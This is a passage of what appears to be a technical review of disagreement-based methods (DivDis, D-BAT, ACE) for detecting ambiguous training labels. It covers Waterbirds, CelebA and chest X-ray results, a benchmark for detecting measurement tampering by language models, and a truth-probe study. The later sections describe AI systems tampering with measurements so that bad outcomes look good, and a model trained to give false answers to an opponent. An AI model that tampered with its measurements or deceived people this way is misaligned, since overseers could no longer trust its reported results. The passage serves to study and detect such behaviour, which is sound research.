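Lee and colleagues argue that DivDis needs no target labels for tuning. They trained it on Waterbirds with 16 combinations of λ₁, the weight on mutual information, and λ₂, the weight on the class-balance term. For each combination they measured average accuracy on held-out source images, and both average and worst-group accuracy on target images. The three accuracies tended to rise and fall together, so Lee and colleagues concluded that a user could choose the weights by source accuracy alone. A similar grid on CelebA, the celebrity photographs, showed the same trend.

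Daniels and colleagues expect choosing models by source validation loss to fail under complete correlation, because a head that uses only the background can then classify the source data perfectly. On five data sets with complete correlation, they found that source validation loss was roughly uncorrelated with DivDis's test error. For ACE, a lower source loss tended to go with a higher test error, so choosing by source loss would favour the worse models. For D-BAT, source loss was a good guide to test error.

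The two groups used different data. Lee and colleagues label their grid "Waterbirds" and call the version with complete correlation Waterbirds-CC. Their list of settings gives the full range of weights only for Waterbirds and fixes λ₁ at 10 for Waterbirds-CC. The grid therefore almost certainly used the standard source data, which has 240 exceptions to the correlation (184 of one kind and 56 of the other). The next table shows how these exceptions would affect the average source accuracy of two ideal heads.

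| What the two heads follow | Standard Waterbirds | Waterbirds-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow the background | 95% | 100% |
| One follows the background, the other the bird | 97.5% | 100% |
| Both follow the bird | 100% | 100% |

On the standard data, source accuracy can show that a head has learned the bird, but only through the exceptions, which are about 50 of every 1,000 held-out images. On Waterbirds-CC, all three pairs look equally good. The different source data therefore explain most of the apparent contradiction. Lee and colleagues show no grid for Waterbirds-CC, and Daniels and colleagues do not report their correlations for the standard version, so neither result refutes the other. The measures also differ, since Daniels and colleagues count errors on both concepts, while Lee and colleagues score only the bird.

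The table also shows that on standard Waterbirds, source accuracy is highest when both heads classify the bird and agree on every image. Tuning for source accuracy could therefore produce a good bird classifier while removing the disagreement a detector needs to show that the background could also predict the labels.

Even under complete correlation, source accuracy may still help rule out disagreement weights that are too large. If the disagreement loss forces a head to mislabel ordinary target images, the head will probably mislabel similar source images. This may be why source loss worked for D-BAT, whose loss rewards disagreement on every target image. But source accuracy cannot show that a weight is too small, because two heads that both rely on the background fit the source labels perfectly.

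The result for ACE may have a similar explanation. A vehicle is harder to recognise than a digit, so a head that has switched to the vehicle will usually fit the source labels a little less well. Choosing the lowest source loss would then favour two heads that both use the digit.

### The low but stable score on CelebA

Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with earlier methods under two ways of tuning. One of the earlier methods, JTT (Just Train Twice), trains a model, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. The table gives worst-group test accuracies, and its columns show which measure the researchers used to choose the settings.

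| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Tuning on the worst group requires labels for the background or gender in each validation image as well as the intended class. Without those extra labels, JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. DivDis lost less than 5 points on Waterbirds and none on CelebA, which supports the claim that it is less sensitive to how the user tunes it.

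On CelebA, though, DivDis's scores were identical but low, at 55.0 percent. Random guessing would give about 50 percent in every group, and JTT tuned on the worst group scored 26 points higher than DivDis. The identical scores suggest that no setting in the grid worked well, so better tuning would not have helped.

The average-accuracy columns also do not test tuning on source labels alone. Lee and colleagues state that for these columns they assume labelled target data, though without labels for background or gender. The 81.0 percent on Waterbirds therefore depends on target labels beyond the 16 used to choose a head. The evidence for tuning on source labels alone comes from the grids.

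### Labelled target images in the D-BAT experiments

Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled validation images to choose both the weight α and the better of two models. In the digit and vehicle experiment, these images paired digits and vehicles at random and were labelled by vehicle. They therefore included labelled mixed pairs, although the method is supposed to work without labels for those pairs.

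For Waterbirds, they used the official validation photographs as the unlabelled target set, but also used the labels of those photographs to choose among six values of α. For Office-Home, they chose among seven values using the labels of validation photographs from the same real-world collection as the test photographs.

A user with this many target labels would hardly need a detector. On Waterbirds-CC, the background alone is enough to classify every source image, and an ordinary network averages only 60.5 percent accuracy on target images. Testing that network on the labelled target photographs would reveal the problem, and inspecting its errors would probably show that it relies on the background. D-BAT could still help train a better classifier, but the experiment does not show that D-BAT can warn a user who has no target labels.

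The tissue images are a better test in this respect, because the validation labels came from a different hospital than the test images. D-BAT still did much better than ordinary training on these images, so the tuning labels evidently don't have to come from the exact setting where the classifier will be used.

### Choosing the best head after the test

Benoit and colleagues assume an oracle that always picks the best head, reasoning that no selection method can recover a concept that none of the heads has learned. This makes sense for studying what training produces, but it overstates what a user would get.

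Suppose the worst-group accuracies of several heads vary randomly around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the variation is roughly normal, the best of two heads will average about 53 percent and the best of five about 56. A user would need enough labels to identify the best head to get this gain.

The oracle makes Benoit and colleagues' negative results more convincing. For example, when they found that extra heads did not help, they had already scored each ensemble by its best head. A user choosing a head with a few labels could not have done better.

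Decisions made before training can matter as much as the choice of head. With a supervised ResNet50, Benoit and colleagues measured 70.5 percent worst-group accuracy for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, compared with 82.4 percent in the original paper by Lee and colleagues, even though they used an oracle. Lee and colleagues had rebuilt the Waterbirds photographs from scratch, while Benoit and colleagues used a standard release and turned off DivDis's random alterations of the training images to make the comparison with D-BAT fairer. Either change, or other differences in training, could explain the 12-point gap.

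### Chest X-rays sampled by the presence of a drain

The unlabelled set can also contain the information. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on chest X-rays of pneumothorax, a condition in which air collects around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it with a thin tube that drains the air. Many of the X-rays that show the disease also show the tube, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. It will then do worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

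This is a naturally occurring rival concept, unlike the artificial pairs of digits and vehicles. Lee and colleagues trained two heads and used 16 labels to choose one. The table gives the AUC for all X-rays, then separately for diseased patients with and without a drain. Pseudo-labelling, the second method, trains a network on its own predictions for the unlabelled images.

| Method | All X-rays | Disease with a drain | Disease without a drain |
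|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.835 | 0.904 | 0.721 |
| DivDis | 0.836 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

DivDis improved most on patients without a drain and did very slightly worse on those with one, which suggests that the chosen head relied a little more on the lung. Pseudo-labelling also used unlabelled images but gained only 0.004 on the same patients, so the extra images alone probably don't explain DivDis's gain of 0.020. That gain is small, and the head still recognised the disease much better when a drain was present.

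The unlabelled set contained equal numbers of X-rays with and without a drain. Sampling it this way required knowing whether each candidate image showed a drain, which amounts to a label for the rival concept. The 16 labels reported for head selection do not include these drain labels. The balance also affects training, because the results of disagreement losses depend on how often the concepts conflict.

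A hospital could build this set only if it already suspected drains, and in that case it could measure its classifier's accuracy on untreated patients directly or use DFR to refit the last layer on balanced examples. The experiment shows that DivDis can reduce reliance on a known natural rival. Testing it as a detector would require an unlabelled set that nobody had sorted by drain.

Kirichenko and colleagues make a related point about a method with several prediction heads, evidently DivDis. It may not need group labels for validation, but the validation set must still contain enough examples from the rare groups for the heads to disagree.

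### How ACE matches heads to concepts and sets its bound

Daniels and colleagues use test labels to match ACE heads to concepts, but this gives the method little help. With two heads there are only two possible matches, and a user could often choose between them by labeling a few images on which the heads disagree. Heads that blend the two concepts would score poorly under either match.

The lower bound on the mix rate is harder to set. Daniels and colleagues propose inferring it by running ACE with many bounds and comparing the validation losses. ACE averages its loss over the images it selects, so losses at different bounds are roughly comparable. For a correct pair of heads, the loss rises once the bound exceeds the true mix rate.

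If the loss jumps between two bounds, a user can infer that the mix rate lies between them. The change may be less sharp in practice because the heads must relearn the concepts at each bound.

Daniels and colleagues varied both the total bound and the bound on the rarer kind of conflict. Validation loss was a very good guide to the mix rate on two sets of paired images and a moderately good one on Waterbirds-CC and the celebrity faces. They suggest choosing the highest bound whose loss is in the lowest 20 percent. The paper is unclear about what "lowest 20 percent" means, because one passage refers to the 20th percentile of a smoothed estimate of the losses and another to 20 percent of their range.

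They chose this threshold after seeing the true mix rates and test results, and they call it ad hoc. The experiment therefore shows that validation loss is informative about the mix rate, but not that a user could find the right threshold on new data. A fairer test would apply the same threshold to data sets that were not used to choose it.

The rule can also fail if one head is a dataset detector that disagrees with the digit head on every target image. The ACE loss then stays at 0.04 even with a bound of 1, so the rule would choose that bound whatever the true mix rate is. Validation loss shows how much confident disagreement the heads can produce, an amount that equals the mix rate only if they have learned the two concepts.

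### Tuning without target labels

ACE also uses validation loss to choose its other settings. This loss includes the usual loss on held-out source labels and the disagreement loss on held-out target images, which need no labels. Daniels and colleagues weight the disagreement loss at 1 here, whatever weight they used in training. Otherwise a setting could look better just because it gave the disagreement loss less weight.

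Total validation loss correlated almost perfectly with ACE's test accuracy. For DivDis and D-BAT, the correlation depended on whether the mix rate suited the method. At a mix rate of 0.5, for example, choosing the lowest total loss for D-BAT could favour a dataset detector over a correct vehicle head.

Daniels and colleagues tuned the weights at each data set's usual mix rate, typically close to 0.5, and kept those weights when they changed the mix rate. A user with only one target set could not tune at one mix rate and reuse the weights at another, but Daniels and colleagues found that the best weights varied little. They also stopped using total validation loss as the selection rule for D-BAT on standard Waterbirds because it gave poor results. A user without target labels would not have seen those results, so the choice of selection rule can also depend on labels.

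Daniels and colleagues cite *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz for the wider objection that tuning a method on target labels violates its assumption that none are available. Lee and colleagues can reply that earlier methods also used labelled target data for tuning, so their 16 queries required nothing that the competing methods lacked. That makes the comparison between classifiers fairer, but it doesn't help a user who has no target labels.

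Research on milder correlations offers several ways to reduce the need for labels, such as making a method less sensitive to its settings. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) introduces AFR, which needs no group labels for training. On Waterbirds, AFR improved worst-group accuracy at every tested value of one important setting, from 0 to 30. Its best results still required a validation set with group labels, as did JTT's.

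Another approach replaces the true groups with estimated ones. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters training images by their visual features, assigns the validation images to the same clusters, and chooses settings by accuracy on the worst cluster. This worked well on data sets where the correlation had exceptions. When the correlation is complete, the source images include no water birds on land, so accuracy on that combination can't be measured however the images are clustered.

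In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis and colleagues (2023) address a harder case, where some combinations of attributes never appear in training. They use self-supervised learning to adjust the classifier's scores and choose settings without group labels. On five data sets, their method outperformed others that used no group information and rivalled some that used it for validation. This is good evidence that a user can tune a robust classifier without labelling the rival concept. But they caution that existing benchmarks differ from real cases where nobody knows the biased combinations. A more robust classifier also does not by itself show that the labels were ambiguous.

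A user could also tune a detector without target labels by planting a rival feature, such as a coloured mark, and checking which settings make one head follow the mark and another ignore it. However, a subtler rival might need a larger weight on disagreement or longer training.

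## Detecting falsified measurements with language models

Developers often train AI systems on measurements of a result because they cannot check the result itself. For example, they may reward a model when its code passes a set of tests. Measurement tampering means making the measurements look good without achieving the result. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) provides data for testing whether a detector can tell a good outcome from one where only the measurements look good.

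The intended concept is whether the outcome occurred, and the rival concept is whether every measurement is positive. The source data are a trusted set of simple cases that people understand well enough to rule out tampering. The two concepts agree on every trusted case, so the correlation is complete. The target set contains harder, untrusted cases without outcome labels. The table shows its make-up in Diamond in a Vault, one of the benchmark's data sets.

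| Untrusted example | Outcome | All measurements positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| Fake positive | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| All measurements negative | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| Measurements inconsistent | 0 | 0 | 15% |

The concepts conflict only on fake positives, so the mix rate is 0.1. Unlike most users of an ambiguity detector, the developers here know the rival concept in advance, because anyone who uses measurements as labels can foresee that a classifier may learn to predict the measurements instead of the outcome.

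### Programs and stories

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two of the benchmark's four data sets. Diamond in a Vault consists of short Python programs that start with a diamond in a list called a vault. A protector and a robber act on the vault. The outcome is whether the vault still contains a diamond at the end, and three measurements check properties of the vault's contents. The 5,000 trusted programs use only actions from 29 easy templates, while the 20,000 untrusted ones also use 76 hard templates.

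The other data set, Generated Stories, has 3,825 training examples, of which 11 percent are trusted. GPT-4 wrote the stories, each about an AI that must earn a set profit by a deadline. GPT-4 also judged whether the company would really have the money and what an auditor would find in three separate checks. The trusted stories are in deliberately simple English.

Daniels and colleagues used CodeGen-350M, a small model trained on code, for the programs and Pythia-1B for the stories. As in the benchmark, they first trained each model to predict the measurements. They then compared ACE (with a bound of 0.1 on the mix rate) and DivDis with three other methods. The first baseline was a probe, a small classifier on the model's internal features, trained to separate good from bad outcomes in the trusted set. The second baseline was the model's own prediction of whether all the measurements would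 be positive. The third method, a probe for evidence of tampering, had the best results in the original benchmark.

### How the methods ranked

The metric is AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for images. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake positive. The results are averages over eight random seeds.

| Method | Diamond in a Vault | Generated Stories |
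|---|---|---|
| Probe for evidence of tampering | 0.985 | 0.961 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | within 0.01 of the probe | second |
| DivDis | third | third, further behind ACE |
| The two baselines | lowest | lowest |

Both disagreement methods therefore beat the baselines on text, using language models far larger than the image networks in most of the earlier tests. This is encouraging, but a detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors. If the scores of real and fake positives form two bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.985, a threshold that catches 95 percent of the fake positives would also flag about 8 percent of the real ones. At 0.961, it would flag about 20 percent.

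Such a threshold can be chosen without outcome labels. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores of two detectors on the diamond programs, aiming to miss 5 percent of the fake positives. The detectors missed 3.8 and 3.5 percent. The researchers warn that this may be harder on real data, where each kind of positive could form several clusters.

Daniels and colleagues caution against comparing their scores directly with the earlier ones. They report that the tampering probe originally scored 0.95 and 0.86, well below their own results. They suspect that the models trained to predict measurements differed because of random starting weights and data order, but they do not rule out a more substantial difference. For the stories, the original benchmark also used a larger Pythia model, with 1.4 billion parameters. A gain of ten points for the same method on the same stories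 suggests that the starting model can matter as much as the choice of detector.

### What ACE was given in advance

One of two pieces of prior knowledge that made the task easier for ACE was the direction of disagreement. Daniels and colleagues assumed that tampering never occurs when the outcome is good, so they trained ACE on only one pattern, in which the outcome head predicts 0 and the measurement head predicts 1. This excludes half of the ways two heads can disagree. It also identifies the outcome head as the one that predicts 0 on disputed examples, so a user needs no labelled target examples to select it.

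Developers could often know this direction without target labels, because training rewards positive measurements and so favours errors that make a bad outcome look good. This assumption is less reliable for the stories, some of which describe a third party trying to make the AI look as if it failed. AUROC doesn't reveal any problem this causes, because it compares only examples whose measurements are all positive.

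The second piece of knowledge was the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues put the share of fake positives at about 10 percent, which matches ACE's bound of 0.1. The bound also holds in the original story data, where fake positives make up 13 percent of all training examples, or about 15 percent of the untrusted ones. A developer who didn't know how often tampering occurred would have had to guess the bound or infer it from validation loss.

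A mix rate of 0.1 is much less suitable for DivDis. In the diamond data, 40 percent of the untrusted programs have a good outcome and 50 percent have only positive measurements. If these two properties were independent, they would conflict on 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the programs. The correct pair of heads conflicts on only 0.1 of the programs and has a mutual information of 0.42, compared with 0.69 for two copies of the measurement head. The DivDis loss is therefore lower for the correct pair than for two copies, but it would be lower still if the outcome head also rejected many real positives.

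This probably explains some of ACE's lead, but not all of it. In the stories, independent concepts would conflict on about 39 percent of the untrusted examples, compared with the actual 15 percent. This mismatch is smaller than the one for the diamonds, yet DivDis fell further behind. Since ACE also had the direction of disagreement, the comparison cannot show how much its selective loss contributed.

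### Harder examples as a source of disagreement

As Daniels and colleagues warn, the heads could also disagree where the concepts agree, because the untrusted examples are harder as a whole.

Suppose the outcome head learns to predict 1 only if the measurements look good and the program is simple. This rule fits every trusted label. Of every 100 untrusted programs, 40 are real positives and 10 are fake positives. If the head predicts 0 for the 10 most complicated of these 50, that is as much disagreement as a bound of 0.1 requires, and the ACE loss can be close to its minimum. But if complexity is unrelated to whether the diamond is there, about eight of those 10 will be real positives, and the detector's AUROC would be 0.5.

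ACE did far better than this on the diamond programs, so its head must have learned something related to the outcome, though part of what it learned might have been novelty. Roger and colleagues trained a probe only to distinguish trusted from untrusted examples with positive measurements. Its training data didn't label which untrusted examples were fake, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the diamond programs, because the fake positives tended to look less like the trusted examples than the real positives did. A probe that only tells the two datasets apart can therefore score well here without tracking the diamond. ACE scored higher, but in a different set of runs.

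The choice of test examples also makes it harder to tell what a head has learned. The diamond validation set leaves out programs in which the diamond is still there but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. These programs could distinguish a head that tracks the diamond from one that detects signs of tampering. Roger and colleagues left them out because either kind of detector could remove the incentive to tamper. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a high score therefore does not show that ACE recovered the intended concept.

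### What the tampering probe used

Unlike the disagreement losses, the probe for evidence of tampering uses inconsistencies among an example's measurements. When some are positive and others negative, something has probably gone wrong. The probe learns to distinguish these inconsistent examples from the trusted ones, using the internal features of the model that predicts measurements. It then scores the examples whose measurements are all positive, on the assumption that successful tampering resembles failed tampering.

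In the diamond data, 15 percent of the untrusted programs have inconsistent measurements, so the probe trains on 3,000 examples that closely resemble the fake positives it has to detect. ACE and DivDis also trained on the untrusted programs, but without their measurements. The probe has an advantage like that of a bird classifier trained on Waterbirds photographs that include exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background.

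The disagreement methods may also have benefited indirectly from the untrusted measurements. In the original benchmark, the model that predicts measurements learns from both sets, and detectors are supposed to build on that model. If ACE and DivDis started from that model, the untrusted measurements had already shaped their features. Daniels and colleagues describe ACE as working without access to untrusted measurements, but that description would then apply only to the later disagreement training.

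They suggest that ACE could be useful against an AI capable enough never to leave traces of failed tampering. The probe would then have no inconsistent examples to learn from. But they tested ACE only on the benchmark's two data sets that contain strong evidence of failed tampering, not on the two that lack such evidence. In one of the untested data sets, the task is to judge whether a text meets a certain condition, and in the other, whether a program that passes its tests is really correct. On the texts, the tampering probe beat the simple baselines but remained well below a probe trained on the true outcomes. On the programs, none of the techniques that Roger and colleagues tried beat the simplest baselines.

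These two data sets would be a fairer test of the suggestion and a harder one for ACE. Fake positives make up only about 3 percent of the untrusted texts and 5 percent of the untrusted programs, so a bound of 0.1 would be too high. In a batch of 64, ACE could select six examples when only two or three were fake. The tampering probe depends less on this rate. It remained accurate at every mix of real and fake positives that Roger and colleagues tried in the diamond data.

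### Other evidence from language models

Later work on language models has tested related ideas, but not whether disagreement can detect tampering. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) applies head selection to reward models. It keeps many heads and gives more weight to those that best fit a few labelled examples from the new setting. This can adapt a model to preferences that the original labels did not determine, but it requires the new labels.

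Yunis tested whether diversity losses improve ensembles of small language models. He trained the models on simple stories and measured how well they predicted text from Simple English Wikipedia. An ordinary ensemble had a cross-entropy of 7.68. Ensembles trained with three losses that rewarded models for producing different outputs had cross-entropies between 7.66 and 7.69, which was not a significant improvement. Yunis used no unlabelled target set and measured prediction, so the result does not show how well such losses would detect ambiguity.

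Yunis also tried a loss that penalised similarity between the models' internal representations. On images, it had raised accuracy on a new data set from 29.8 to 35.7 percent. In the language models, the representations became less similar, but the gradients of the prediction loss stayed as similar as before. Yunis concludes that the models had satisfied the diversity loss without really changing their predictions. A detector that measured diversity inside the network could thus report differences that have no effect on its answers.

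An experiment on truth probes shows that complete correlation can also mislead classifiers built on language models. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used a game in which a model learns a secret bit from its prompt and should give the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to an opponent. With an ally, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either one.

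In one test, Jayabahu trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model until it always gave the opponent a false answer. A probe fitted on ally conversations then had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in opponent conversations. A score this far below 0.5 means the probe ranked the conversations almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the prescribed answer would. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation, with the true bit as the label, had an AUROC of 1.000.

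Jayabahu fitted two probes on a Llama model under different versions of the instructions. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally conversations, but on the same opponent conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. This is close to what a disagreement detector looks for, although Jayabahu had not trained the probes to disagree. Comparing their rankings would have exposed the ambiguity without any labels from the opponent conversations. Deciding which probe to trust would still have required at least one label or some other knowledge of the truth.
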